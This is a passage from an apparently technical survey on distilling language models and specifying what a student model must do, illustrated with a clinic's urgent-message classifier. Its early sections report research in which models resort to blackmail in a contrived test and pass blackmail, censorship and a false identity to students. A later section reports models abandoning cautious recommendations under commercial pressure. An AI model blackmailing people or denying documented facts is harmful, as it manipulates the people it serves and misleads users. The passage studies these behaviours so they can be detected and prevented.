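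To find what carried the trait, Tang and Yen identified the token flips between the two altered teachers. These occurred at about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving these positions out of the training loss cut the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the two Qwen2.5 students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reliably reduce the gap. Having another model rewrite the answers reduced it in some cases but never eliminated it. The trait also transferred through on-policy distillation, which used no text written by the teachers, though the gaps were only 7 to 9 points.

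The experiment has two main limits. Tang and Yen gave the teachers these traits on purpose, and the effect was weaker when the teacher was a Mistral model. With that teacher, the Granite students barely differed.

### Traits that real teachers pass on

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* studies traits that nobody created for an experiment. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes expresses doubt that the year is 2026, and it resorts to blackmail in a contrived test that gives it the opportunity. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which here means training on written answers, to its base model, using 10,000 prompts from another developer's dataset. Both traits remained when a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the answers, but not when other companies' models did.

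Removing the prompts most closely linked to each trait had almost no effect. For doubts about the date, these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Keeping the prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with another model's removed both traits. A third trait, expressing distress when the student was repeatedly told it was wrong, depended little on which model wrote the answers.

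*Open distillation of hereditary traits* repeated the blackmail experiment with public models. Gemma 4, the teacher, blackmailed almost every time. Training Nemotron on 20,000 of Gemma's answers raised Nemotron's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, but keeping them and replacing their answers with those of a model that rarely blackmailed reduced it to 9%. Almost no blackmail transferred to another student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

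Students can even inherit a false identity. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, the open model OLMo was trained on GPT-4o's responses and then named OpenAI in 7 of 8 answers when asked who it worked for. Training on GPT-5.5's responses had little effect on how it identified itself. Nobody can yet predict which traits will transfer, so developers have to test for the ones that matter.

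### When a trait fails to transfer

In July 2026 CTGT, a company that sells distilled models, reported that censorship had not passed from a Chinese teacher to its students. The company used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, on financial problems. The test had 152 pairs of questions, each matching a subject sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, for example the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, a forum post by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, reports a 45-point gap between the teacher's scores on the two kinds of question for core political topics. Every student stayed within 1 point of its starting model.

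The matched questions control well for general reluctance to discuss politics, and the scores agreed closely with 96 human ratings. But the training data were very narrow. A commenter quotes CTGT's report as listing 220 training prompts and 176 on-policy examples, none about sensitive Chinese subjects. The students also started from a different model than the teacher. Gorlla acknowledges that earlier work on subliminal learning would predict no transfer in these conditions.

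*Open distillation of hereditary traits* got the opposite result with a broader dataset. Its teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied 44% of documented facts on subjects such as Tiananmen Square. The student, a small Llama model, denied about 1% before training and about 35% after training on the teacher's answers to 20,000 general prompts. A filter had found only four China-related examples in this data and removed them. Other political content in the data may explain some of the transfer. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model lowered the student's denial rate to about 5%.

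CTGT's result is therefore reassuring for a company that distils a narrow skill into an unrelated model, but it doesn't show that censorship never transfers. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the study covers one pairing of models, yet presents the findings as undercutting American officials' fears about Chinese models. CTGT has a commercial interest in persuading cautious customers that distillation is safe, although it told Semafor that the models it sells don't use Chinese ones. CTGT has published its questions and code, so others can repeat the test with broader data.

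### Leaving a behaviour out on purpose

Some developers want a student to lack some of its teacher's capabilities. Unlearning is training meant to remove a capability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. It usually suppresses the capability without removing it, and a little further training can bring it back.

Two models can have nearly identical outputs and still differ in what further training can bring out. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small language models that had learned both English and Korean. They trained one of these to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. It still relearned Korean quickly when trained on Korean text. A student that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean much more slowly,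 at about the same rate as the model that had never seen it.

The researchers then used ordinary unlearning to suppress Korean in a teacher and distilled it into a student with random weights. The student kept the English and was much harder to retrain in Korean. Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

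Here $\theta$ is a model's weights, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. A larger $\alpha$ leaves less of the teacher in the student, which makes the capability harder to recover but lengthens distillation. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining would take, and required labels for 0.01% of the original training data.

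The method worked less well on the more realistic task of removing knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma 2 2B. The student resisted relearning better, but its general knowledge score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced the two about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, using only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

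Distillation can thus pass on some traits and not others. The results probably differed because unlearning had removed nearly all signs of Korean from the teacher's outputs, while the harm-accepting teacher's disposition still affected its choice of words. A developer who wants to leave out a behaviour should therefore suppress it in the teacher before collecting any outputs, then test the student by trying to retrain the behaviour.

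### Sorting the differences

Wang recommends classifying differences between student and teacher instead of treating them all as faults, and names four classes. A developer can assign each difference to one of them by asking these questions in order:

1. Has anyone compared the models on cases where this behaviour matters? If not, the difference is **not measured**.
2. Does the student do worse at something its users need, by more than they will tolerate? If so, it is a **harmful loss**.
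3. Did someone decide that the teacher's behaviour was wrong, and does the student do better? If so, it is an **intended correction**.
4. Has the student only lost something its users can do without? If so, it is an **acceptable narrowing**.

For the clinic, the results might be:

| Behaviour | Class |
|---|---|
| The student misses 65 urgent messages that the teacher catches | Harmful loss |
| After the nurses correct the labels, the student catches urgent Spanish messages that the teacher misses | Intended correction |
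| The student can no longer write computer programs | Acceptable narrowing |
| Nobody has tested either model on messages about infants | Not measured |

The answers depend on how the student will be used. For example, losing the ability to write programs would be a harmful loss in a coding assistant. Some differences fit none of the four classes, such as an unplanned improvement. The developer should find out whether users want the improvement and, if they do, add a test for it, because a student trained with another random seed might not have it.

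This procedure sorts the differences between student and teacher, so it can't detect a fault they share. A student that copied the harm-accepting teacher perfectly would pass every comparison with it. The developer should therefore also compare the student with the model it started from, and check whether anyone wanted each change.

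## Letting stakeholders state the behaviour they require

Nobody can tell a harmful loss from an acceptable one without knowing what people need from the model and how much failure they will tolerate. The clinic has assumed, without asking anyone, that missing an urgent message is 50 times as bad as a false flag. It should ask its stakeholders, including the nurses who use the model, the managers who make decisions based on its output and the patients it affects.

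The clinic then has to turn their answers into testable requirements. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a summary of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification, which compares a system with its specification, from validation, which compares both with what people need. A student can pass every test the clinic writes and still not do what patients need if the clinic specified the wrong behaviour.

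### Finding out what an error costs

Few nurses could say exactly how many false flags one missed emergency is worth. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, proposed an indirect method, metric elicitation. It has people choose between pairs of classifiers and infers from their choices how much weight they place on each kind of error. In the simplest case, a person's preferences follow a score of the form

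$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{TP} + w_0 \times \text{TN}$$

Here TP is the share of all cases that a classifier correctly flags, and TN is the share that it correctly leaves alone. Each extra true positive means one fewer miss, and each extra true negative means one fewer false flag, so the ratio $w_1/w_0$ is how many times worse a miss is than a false flag.

The best classifier for this score flags a case when its probability of being positive is at least $w_0/(w_0+w_1)$. With $w_0 = 1$ and $w_1 = 50$, that threshold is 1/51, the same as in decision curve analysis. Each ratio of weights has its own best threshold, so the ratio can be inferred from the threshold a person likes best. People like the results less as the threshold moves away from that point in either direction, so a binary search can find it. Each answer rules out part of the remaining range, and halving the uncertainty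 takes a fixed number of extra questions.

Suppose the clinic's student could catch more urgent messages if the developer lowered its threshold, but would raise more false flags. The clinic shows a nurse pairs of results for the same 10,000 messages:

| First option | Second option | Extra false flags per extra urgent message caught | Nurse's choice | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 missed, 620 false flags | 50 missed, 870 false flags | 25 | Second | Above 25 |
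| 45 missed, 1,070 false flags | 42 missed, 1,250 false flags | 60 | First | 25 to 60 |
| 50 missed, 870 false flags | 45 missed, 1,070 false flags | 40 | Second | 40 to 60 |

Three answers place the ratio between 40 and 60, and the nurse never has to name a number. The clinic's assumed value of 50 would be reasonable for this nurse.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try the method on people. Ten volunteers compared cancer classifiers, shown as diagrams of the results for 100 patients. The recovered weights imply that they considered a missed cancer between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm; for six of them, the ratio was 6 or 7. Each person then compared 15 more pairs, chosen at random. The weights predicted more than 85% of these choices for nine people and 73% for the tenth. Ali and colleagues didn't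 compare this with a simpler rule, such as always choosing the classifier that misses fewer cancers, which might have predicted many of the same choices.

People who are asked what they want may not know, and the interviews in this study partly support this concern. All ten volunteers knew that a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two classifiers than to give a number, which is a reason to ask for comparisons. They also wanted to know more about the consequences of each error, so their answers might have changed with a fuller description. The clinic could test this by repeating some questions a week later and describing the errors differently. If a nurse first says that a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and later says 35, the clinic should work with the whole range instead of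 a single value.

The volunteers were all between 25 and 28, and five reported no knowledge of healthcare, so their ratios don't indicate what doctors or patients would choose. The search was also too coarse in the range the clinic needs. It narrowed the threshold to a range about 3 percentage points wide, and its two lowest possible results correspond to ratios of 63 and 31. A clinic whose threshold is near 2% would do better to search through cost ratios instead of thresholds, as in the table above.

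The formula also gives the thousandth false flag the same weight as the first, which is wrong if the nurses can't finish the queue. The clinic can most easily handle this by setting a separate limit on the number of flags.

*Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to include monetary cost and delay, which also matter, but tests it only on synthetic data. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) presents a related procedure for classifiers that can return several answers when a single answer is too uncertain.

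### Whose preferences count

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, studied how much people disagree about metrics. They recruited 837 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing site and described to them a system that predicts which job applicants an employer will hire. Each participant chose between two imaginary models 20 times. For each choice, they saw ten applicants' race, level of expertise and actual result, along with both models' predictions, which differed for only two applicants.

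From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to seven metrics. Four measured performance: accuracy, sensitivity (the share of hired applicants that the model identifies), specificity (the share of rejected applicants that it identifies) and precision (the share of predicted hires that are correct). The other three measured fairness. Disparate impact compares how often the model predicts success for Black and White applicants. Equality of opportunity makes the same comparison among applicants who were actually hired. The third, which they call counterfactual fairness, is the share of applicants who have high expertise and a favourable prediction. A clustering algorithm then sorted the participants into five groups:

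| People | Metrics they favoured | Metrics they played down |
|---|---|---|
| 377 | Specificity | Precision |
| 368 | Precision | Specificity |
| 41 | Equality of opportunity, counterfactual fairness | Disparate impact |
| 29 | None clearly | Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, equality of opportunity, counterfactual fairness |
| 22 | Disparate impact, specificity | Sensitivity, equality of opportunity |

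The two largest groups, with 89% of the participants, showed no particular interest in fairness. The other 92 people had strong views about it but disagreed with one another. An average over all 837 participants would hide these minority views, much as average accuracy hides poor performance on a subset of the data.

The exact groups are less certain. Seven weights are hard to estimate from twenty choices, and several of the metrics rise and fall together. Precision and specificity both fall when a model wrongly predicts a hire, so it is hard to see why one group would favour precision and another specificity, and part of that division may be noise.

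The choice of participants also shaped the result. Every participant had a job, and 94.8% had experience developing machine-learning models. Unemployed people looking for work, who have the most to lose from such a system, were not included. A clinic would make a similar mistake if it surveyed only patients who use its messaging service, because it would miss those who gave up on it.

A record of the consultation can show who was left out. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) provides a template in which developers record whom they consulted and why, what information they presented and what people said. The developers then list the changes they considered, their reasons for choosing one and its effect on the metrics. This makes it harder to collect opinions for show and ignore them, which critics call "participation washing". A log doesn't ensure that developers consult the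 right people, but an auditor could see from it, for example, that a clinic never spoke to a Spanish-speaking patient.

When stakeholders disagree, the clinic should first check whether the disagreement affects the decision. Suppose a nurse considers a miss 30 times as bad as a false flag and a patient considers it 80 times as bad. Both would prefer the teacher to the current student, because the teacher does less harm at any ratio above 1. But the nurse would choose a threshold for the student that gives 50 misses and 870 false flags, while the patient would choose one that gives 42 misses and 1,250 false flags.

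Someone responsible for the clinic has to decide the second question and explain why, because no calculation can settle it. The clinic can protect small groups by setting a minimum standard for each one, such as a maximum miss rate for messages in Spanish. Unlike an average, a minimum standard can't be met by doing better for the majority. If meeting every standard would cost more than the clinic can afford, it has to say openly which one it will relax.

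### Requirements that include the surroundings

Knowing the cost of an error doesn't tell a developer what the model should do in a particular situation. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with working out what a system must do, deals with this step. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, adapt it to machine learning in a framework called REAL. They start from an established formula:

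$$D, S \models R$$

$D$ stands for assumptions about the world, $S$ for what the system does and $R$ for what stakeholders require. The formula means that if the assumptions hold and the system behaves as specified, it will meet the requirements. REAL searches for realistic situations in which this fails, then changes whichever part is at fault.

The researchers' example is a simulated car that must not hit pedestrians. A neural network detects people, and a separate controller applies the brakes. The researchers varied the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction, as well as the weather, and ignored failures in conditions the car was never meant to handle. The network consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, though it was more reliable with adults. The designers had assumed that pedestrians would be visible, without considering how small a child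 looks to the camera.

A larger network raised the standard accuracy score from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late when a pedestrian was close. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking to the larger network's processing time, which was 7.2 milliseconds instead of 5.6. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers only about 2 centimetres in the extra time, so there was probably another cause. Whatever the cause, a buyer who compared accuracy scores would have chosen a model that still failed the requirement.

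Changing the rest of the system while leaving the network as it was helped more. When the car braked gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%, it hit a child in 2 of 25 runs instead of in every run. These results come from a small number of runs in one simulator, so they are weak evidence about real roads.

REAL also lets developers change the requirement or the assumptions, for example by stating how much fog the car can handle. This can make claims about the car more accurate, but it also makes it easy to exclude failures instead of fixing them. A developer could, for instance, declare that the car is only for roads without children. Developers should therefore get approval from the people who set the requirement before narrowing it.

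### Turning behaviour into tests

CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests language models the way software testers test programs, with many small tests of specific abilities. It has three kinds of test. The simplest gives the model an easy input, such as "I have chest pain", with a known answer. The second makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different patient name, and checks a metamorphic relation like those in the tests on code. The third makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "and I can't breathe" should never make a message seem less urgent.

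For *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who work on machine-learning products about how they test behaviour. All of them tried to improve aggregate metrics, but one said that a model could do very well on training data and much worse in the product. Ten had written test sets for particular behaviours. The other eight wanted to test in more detail than they did, and one said that no suitable system was easy to set up.

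The researchers then built Zeno, a tool that lets a user select a slice of the data, set a minimum score for it and see which versions of a model fail. In their toy example, a classifier must be more than 70% accurate on dogs with pointy ears. A developer could run the same tests on a teacher, its student and every later student.

Two of the interviews are especially relevant to distillation. One company had to change its speech-recognition supplier after an update stopped transcribing filler words such as "um", which its product needed. Many customers would have considered the cleaner transcripts an improvement, so a general quality score might not have revealed the loss. Another practitioner had the opposite worry, that a test set can grow so large that hardly any new model passes. The clinic should therefore decide which failures would block a student and which it would only record.

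A test with a pass or fail result doesn't show how close a model came to failing. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose expressing a behaviour as a number that can vary by degrees. They study agents trained by reinforcement learning, but note that the idea also applies to classifiers and language models. For them, a behaviour consists of actions that an agent tends to choose, recurs across many occasions, can be stronger or weaker, and is limited to certain situations. Most of their examples have the form

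$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\big[g(\pi(\cdot \mid o))\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $D$ is a fixed collection of situations and $g$ turns the model's action probabilities into a score. To measure tailgating, for instance, they take situations in which a car is close behind another and average the probability that it does *not* slow down.

The clinic should set its requirement on how many of 100 messages about chest pain the student misses, not on the average probability of "urgent", because a student with a high average can still miss patients. With a threshold of 2%, a student that gives every message a probability of 3% catches all 100. A student that gives 99% to 95 messages and 1% to the other five averages 94% but misses five patients. The clinic should still use the probabilities as a warning, since a small change to the first student could make it miss everything.

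Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the situations can be very difficult. The choice of output matters too. Their example for sycophancy measures how likely a language model is to write "You're right to push back", so a model that flattered users with different phrases would score well.

### Rubrics and written specifications

A reply to a patient can be good in many ways, so comparing it with one correct answer isn't enough. Instead, an expert can write a rubric, a list of things that a good reply should do or avoid, with points for each. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, doctors wrote rubrics for conversations about health, and a language model judges which criteria each reply meets.

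Adding up the points creates another average, with the usual problem. Here is an invented rubric for replies to a patient with severe chest pain:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance now | 8 | No | Yes |
| Is easy to understand | 4 | Yes | No |
| Doesn't guess at a diagnosis | 4 | Yes | No |
| Asks about other symptoms | 4 | Yes | No |
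| Total | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Reply A scores higher, but reply B is more likely to save the patient. The clinic could avoid ranking A above B by giving zero to any reply that fails the first criterion, as FrontierCode does with code whose faults would stop maintainers from merging it.

Developers of general-purpose models can't write a rubric for every conversation, so some publish a specification that describes in ordinary language how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against OpenAI's Model Spec and similar documents from Anthropic and Google, with 20 prompts for each statement in them. When a model from the same developer judged the answers, Anthropic's models followed their own document in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%.

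These figures can't be used to rank the developers, because each wrote a different document. They also don't show how often the models break the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that ranged from poor to demanding tests of each statement. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

One statement in the Model Spec told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give a disclaimer and general advice instead of advice that could cause immediate injury if it was wrong. When several models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, the study's judges marked them as violating the statement. Ahmed and colleagues consider the answers helpful and the statement badly worded. They warn that training a model on such judgements would optimise the wrong proxy.

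Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched systematically for such problems. They generated more than 300,000 requests that bring two values into conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers gave the requests to 12 models and looked for the requests on which the models' answers differed most.

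Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five failed the check on 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where their answers differed widely. The researchers reason that five very different answers should include at least one good one, so if all five fail, the specification may be contradictory or unclear. Their reading of individual cases supports this, although models from one company could also share a fault.

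The judges were three language models, and each pair agreed only about 70% of the time. Their agreement was moderate after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the same words. A clinic can check its own draft requirements for this problem by having three nurses apply each one to the same 50 messages. If the nurses reach different answers, the clinic should rewrite the requirement before testing any model.

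### "Never leave a patient with chest pain waiting"

Suppose this sentence comes up again and again when the clinic talks to nurses and patients. Everyone agrees with it, but a developer can't test it. A testable version might look like this, although clinicians would have to settle the details:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Any message reporting pain, pressure or tightness in a patient's chest today, in English or Spanish |
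| Expected output | The model flags the message as urgent |
| Variants | Spelling mistakes; a relative writing for the patient; a description without the word "pain"; chest pain in the last line of a request for a repeat prescription |
| Exception | The message mentions only past chest pain that a doctor has already assessed, such as a request for test results |
| Tolerated failures | The model misses at most 1% of covered messages in each language, and flags at most 10% of the exceptions |

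Each part answers a question that the original sentence left open. "Never" can't be tested, because even 300 messages without a miss would be compatible with a miss rate of about 1%. Naming a rate also makes people consider its consequences. If the clinic receives 500 such messages a year, a 1% miss rate means about five patients will wait. Stakeholders who find that unacceptable can ask how many extra false flags would reduce the number to two. Metric elicitation offers them this kind of choice.

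The limit on exceptions prevents a student from meeting the requirement by flagging every message. The clinic would also need a limit on the share of routine messages flagged, perhaps 5%, which is roughly the teacher's current rate.

Whether patients are left waiting depends on staff as well as the model, because a flag helps only if a nurse reads it. The requirement therefore depends on an assumption about staff, like the visibility assumption in the driving example. If nobody reads messages at night, patients will be left waiting even if the model is perfect. The clinic might then add an automatic reply that tells patients with chest pain to call an ambulance.

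The clinic should also test the teacher against the requirement before using it to train a student. The clinic may have too few real messages about chest pain for a test. Nurses can write more, but invented messages tend to be clearer than real ones from frightened patients, so the clinic should report the results for the two kinds separately.

The best time to write these requirements down is before training. *Learning by Design* (Enni and Assent, 2021) offers eight questions for documenting what developers expect of a model, and compares the result to scientists registering an experiment before they run it. The record helps a team distinguish a student model that fails to do what they intended from one that does what they intended but proves unhelpful. It also makes it harder for the team to quietly raise the tolerated failure rate after a disappointing test.

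### When the list becomes the target

Goodhart's law also applies to stated requirements. A developer who knows that the clinic will test messages about chest pain could train the student on hundreds of them. The student might learn to react to the word "chest" and still miss a patient who writes "an elephant is sitting on me". It might also get worse at recognising strokes, which the clinic didn't list.

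The purpose of training a student is to make it do what people require, so the requirement can't be kept secret. The harm comes from tests that are narrower than the requirement. The clinic can publish the requirement and a few examples, but keep most of the test messages private and replace them after frequent use. As another safeguard, Rachum and colleagues suggest using measures of behaviour to understand a model while continuing to train it on its original objective. This keeps the measures independent but gives up a direct way to fix the behaviour. A compromise is to train on some variants and test on others.

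No list of requirements will contain everything that matters. A heart attack doesn't always cause chest pain, for instance, so a student could meet a requirement about chest pain and still miss one. Nurses should therefore keep reading a random sample of the messages the model didn't flag, and add a requirement when they find a new kind of failure.

### What a vendor's model will not let an organisation choose

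An organisation can write a clear requirement and find that no instruction makes a vendor's model follow it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls the range of recommendations that users can get from a model its behavioural feasible set. In Park's account, the vendor's training limits how far instructions can move a model from its default behaviour, and this limit is a maximum KL divergence. If a model chooses one of two options with probability $p_0$ by default, making the other option equally likely requires a divergence of at least

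$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4\,p_0(1-p_0)}$$

This is 0.51 when the default probability is 90% and 1.61 when it is 99%, so a strong default is much harder to reverse. But nobody outside the company can observe the actual limit, so Park has to infer it from how models behave.

Park gave four models 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and one that favoured the organisation's commercial goals. In one, contamination at a food factory is rising but still below the legal limit, and the company can either keep producing or stop to investigate. For each dilemma where a model preferred the cautious option, Park added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and counted how often the preference reversed:

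| Model | Dilemmas where it preferred caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after instruction training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The vendors' choices also differed by subject. Neither commercial model ever reversed its preference on physical safety or honesty, but GPT-5 mini reversed its preference on the welfare of third parties in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 11%.

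In a second experiment, Park had both versions of Llama rank five groups by priority. The untrained version put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After instruction training, the model put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The overall imbalance between the groups hardly changed, so training had replaced one set of priorities with another. An organisation that asks such a model for neutral advice may adopt its priorities without noticing.

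Park concludes that better prompts can't solve this problem, but the experiment is too narrow to establish that. It used three short descriptions of pressure, none of which stated a company policy or gave a specific reason why the cautious option was wrong. The comparison with untrained Llama also exaggerates the loss of flexibility. Even in the dilemmas where that model usually chose caution, it did so only 58% of the time, so slight pressure could change its usual choice. Resisting pressure is also often desirable, since most people would want a model to recommend investigating contaminated food even if the company was short of money.

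The problem is more serious when the organisation has a good reason. The clinic doesn't want to flag patients who are only asking for old test results, but a cautious model might flag any mention of chest pain, whatever its instructions. The clinic can find out whether the model does this by testing the exceptions with and without an instruction to leave them unflagged. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model, as Park recommends, because an update can change what instructions can achieve.

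If the instruction makes no difference, the clinic can choose another vendor or have a nurse handle the exceptions. It can also train its own student model, though Park's study doesn't cover this option because it considers only models whose training the organisation doesn't control. A student that learns only from the vendor's answers will probably learn to flag the exceptions too, so the clinic will need to supply the right answers for those messages itself.

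## Training and repairing a student to meet requirements

Suppose the clinic has agreed two limits with its stakeholders. The student may miss at most 10% of urgent messages, which is the teacher's rate, and may flag at most 5% of routine ones. The current student flags only 4.3% of routine messages, but it misses 40% of urgent ones. Its developer can bring the limits in at several points:

| Where the requirement enters | What the developer does | What this needs |
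|---|---|---|
| Data | Adds examples of the behaviour | Prompts that make the teacher show it |
| Loss | Makes some failures count more, or limits their rate | A way to score failures during training |
| Sampling | Trains on text the student wrote | A teacher whose probabilities the developer can read |
| Design | Searches for an architecture that does well on several aims | Many training runs |
| Release | Withholds any student that fails a held-out test | Labelled cases that training never used |
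| Repair | Adjusts a finished student's weights | The weights, and pairs of good and bad answers |

### Adding examples or weight

If the teacher warns about a dangerous drug combination in one answer out of 5,000, a developer who samples prompts at random needs about a million answers to collect 200 warnings. The developer could get the same number from 250 questions about dangerous combinations if the teacher warned in 80% of its answers to them. Choosing prompts this way requires only the teacher's text, so it works with a vendor's model. It can't teach the student a behaviour that the teacher lacks, such as recognising urgent messages in Spanish, so the nurses would have to label those messages themselves.

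The student may learn to warn patients whenever they mention two drugs, instead of only when the combination is harmful. The developer will see this only by testing harmless combinations too, and can prevent it by including some in the training data.

Extra examples can also distort the student's probabilities. If the developer raises the share of urgent messages in the training data from 2% to 20%, a student trained on the labels will learn odds about 12 times too high. It will give a probability of 20% to a message whose real chance of being urgent is 2%. With the clinic's 2% threshold, it would flag far too many messages, so the developer has to raise the threshold to about 20%. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities largely avoids this problem, because adding similar messages doesn't change the target for each message.

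The developer can multiply the loss on the existing urgent messages by a weight instead of collecting more of them. A weight of 10 has much the same effect as ten copies of each message, including the distortion. It also makes the student more likely to memorise those few messages, in which case it will do well on them and badly on new ones. The developer also can't tell in advance which weight will bring the miss rate down to 10%.

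### Limiting each failure rate

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, recommend replacing penalty weights with rate constraints, which directly limit how often a classifier gives a certain answer on a certain set of cases. Penalty weights can interact in unexpected ways, but a requirement to catch 80% of positive cases in India means the same thing however many other countries have limits. A rate constraint can also cover fairness, for example by keeping the miss rate in Spanish within 2 percentage points of the rate in English.

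For distillation, the developer minimises the usual loss while keeping each failure rate $r_i$ at or below its limit $\varepsilon_i$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_i(\theta) \le \varepsilon_i$$

The choice of rate matters because averaging over all cases can hide failures on the critical ones. *Adaptive Weighting in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) defines a similar problem, in which the student must meet a minimum level of safety. Its measure scores the student's reliability on a chosen set of safety-critical tokens, gives every other token a perfect 1, and averages over all tokens. If 1% of tokens are critical, a student that fails on every critical token still scores 0.99. The clinic avoids this by dividing its misses by the number of urgent messages rather than the total number of messages.

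The standard way to solve such a problem is to combine the loss and the limits in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(r_i(\theta)-\varepsilon_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the weight on one failure rate. Training alternates between adjusting the student to lower the total and adjusting the weights:

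$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,(r_i-\varepsilon_i)\big)$$

A violated limit therefore raises its own weight, and a limit met with room to spare lowers it. Suppose both of the clinic's weights start at 1 and the step size $\eta$ is 5. The student misses 40% of urgent messages, so the weight on misses rises to $1 + 5 \times (0.40 - 0.10) = 2.5$. The next rounds might go like this:

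| Round | Urgent messages missed | New weight on misses | Routine messages flagged | New weight on false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.50 | 4.3% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 15% | 2.75 | 7.0% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 8% | 2.65 | 4.5% | 1.04 |

In the second round the student catches more urgent messages but flags too many routine ones, so both weights rise. By the third it meets both limits, and both weights fall slightly.

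Because a miss rate is a count, a tiny change to the student's weights usually leaves it unchanged, so gradient-based training has no direction to follow. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) describes this as the main obstacle to applying its algorithm to limits on miss rates. Developers therefore use a smooth stand-in. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) works through an example with a 10% limit on misses, like the clinic's. If the classifier flags a case when its score $f$ is positive, the stand-in for a miss is $\max(0,\,1-f)$.

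This stand-in overstates how many urgent messages the student misses. If every urgent message has a score of 0.5, the student misses none of them, but the stand-in averages 50%. A developer who limited the stand-in to 10% would hold the student to a much stricter limit than the clinic asked for. Cotter and colleagues solve this by using the stand-in only to adjust the student and using the real count to adjust the weights.

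They also warn that training a neural network this way may never settle and may swing between students that violate different limits. Their guarantee therefore applies to a random mixture of up to $m+1$ models for $m$ limits. With two limits, the clinic might have three students and pick one at random for each message, so two identical messages could get different answers, which few clinics would accept. The researchers also tested ways to produce a single model, but these have no guarantee.

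The developer can see some of these failures during training. If the miss rate jumps up and down between checkpoints, the training is oscillating. If the weight on a limit keeps rising, the training is failing to meet that limit, perhaps because no student of that size can meet both it and the other limit. A student can also meet a limit on the training data but break it on new messages, which only a test on held-out messages will reveal.

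### Limiting the distance from the teacher

Ordinary distillation already amounts to training under a different limit. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, studied companies' need to update a classifier without changing too many of its decisions. They minimised the new classifier's errors while limiting its average divergence from the old one, and proved that the best solution has the form

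$$h(x) = \lambda\,p(x) + (1-\lambda)\,g(x)$$

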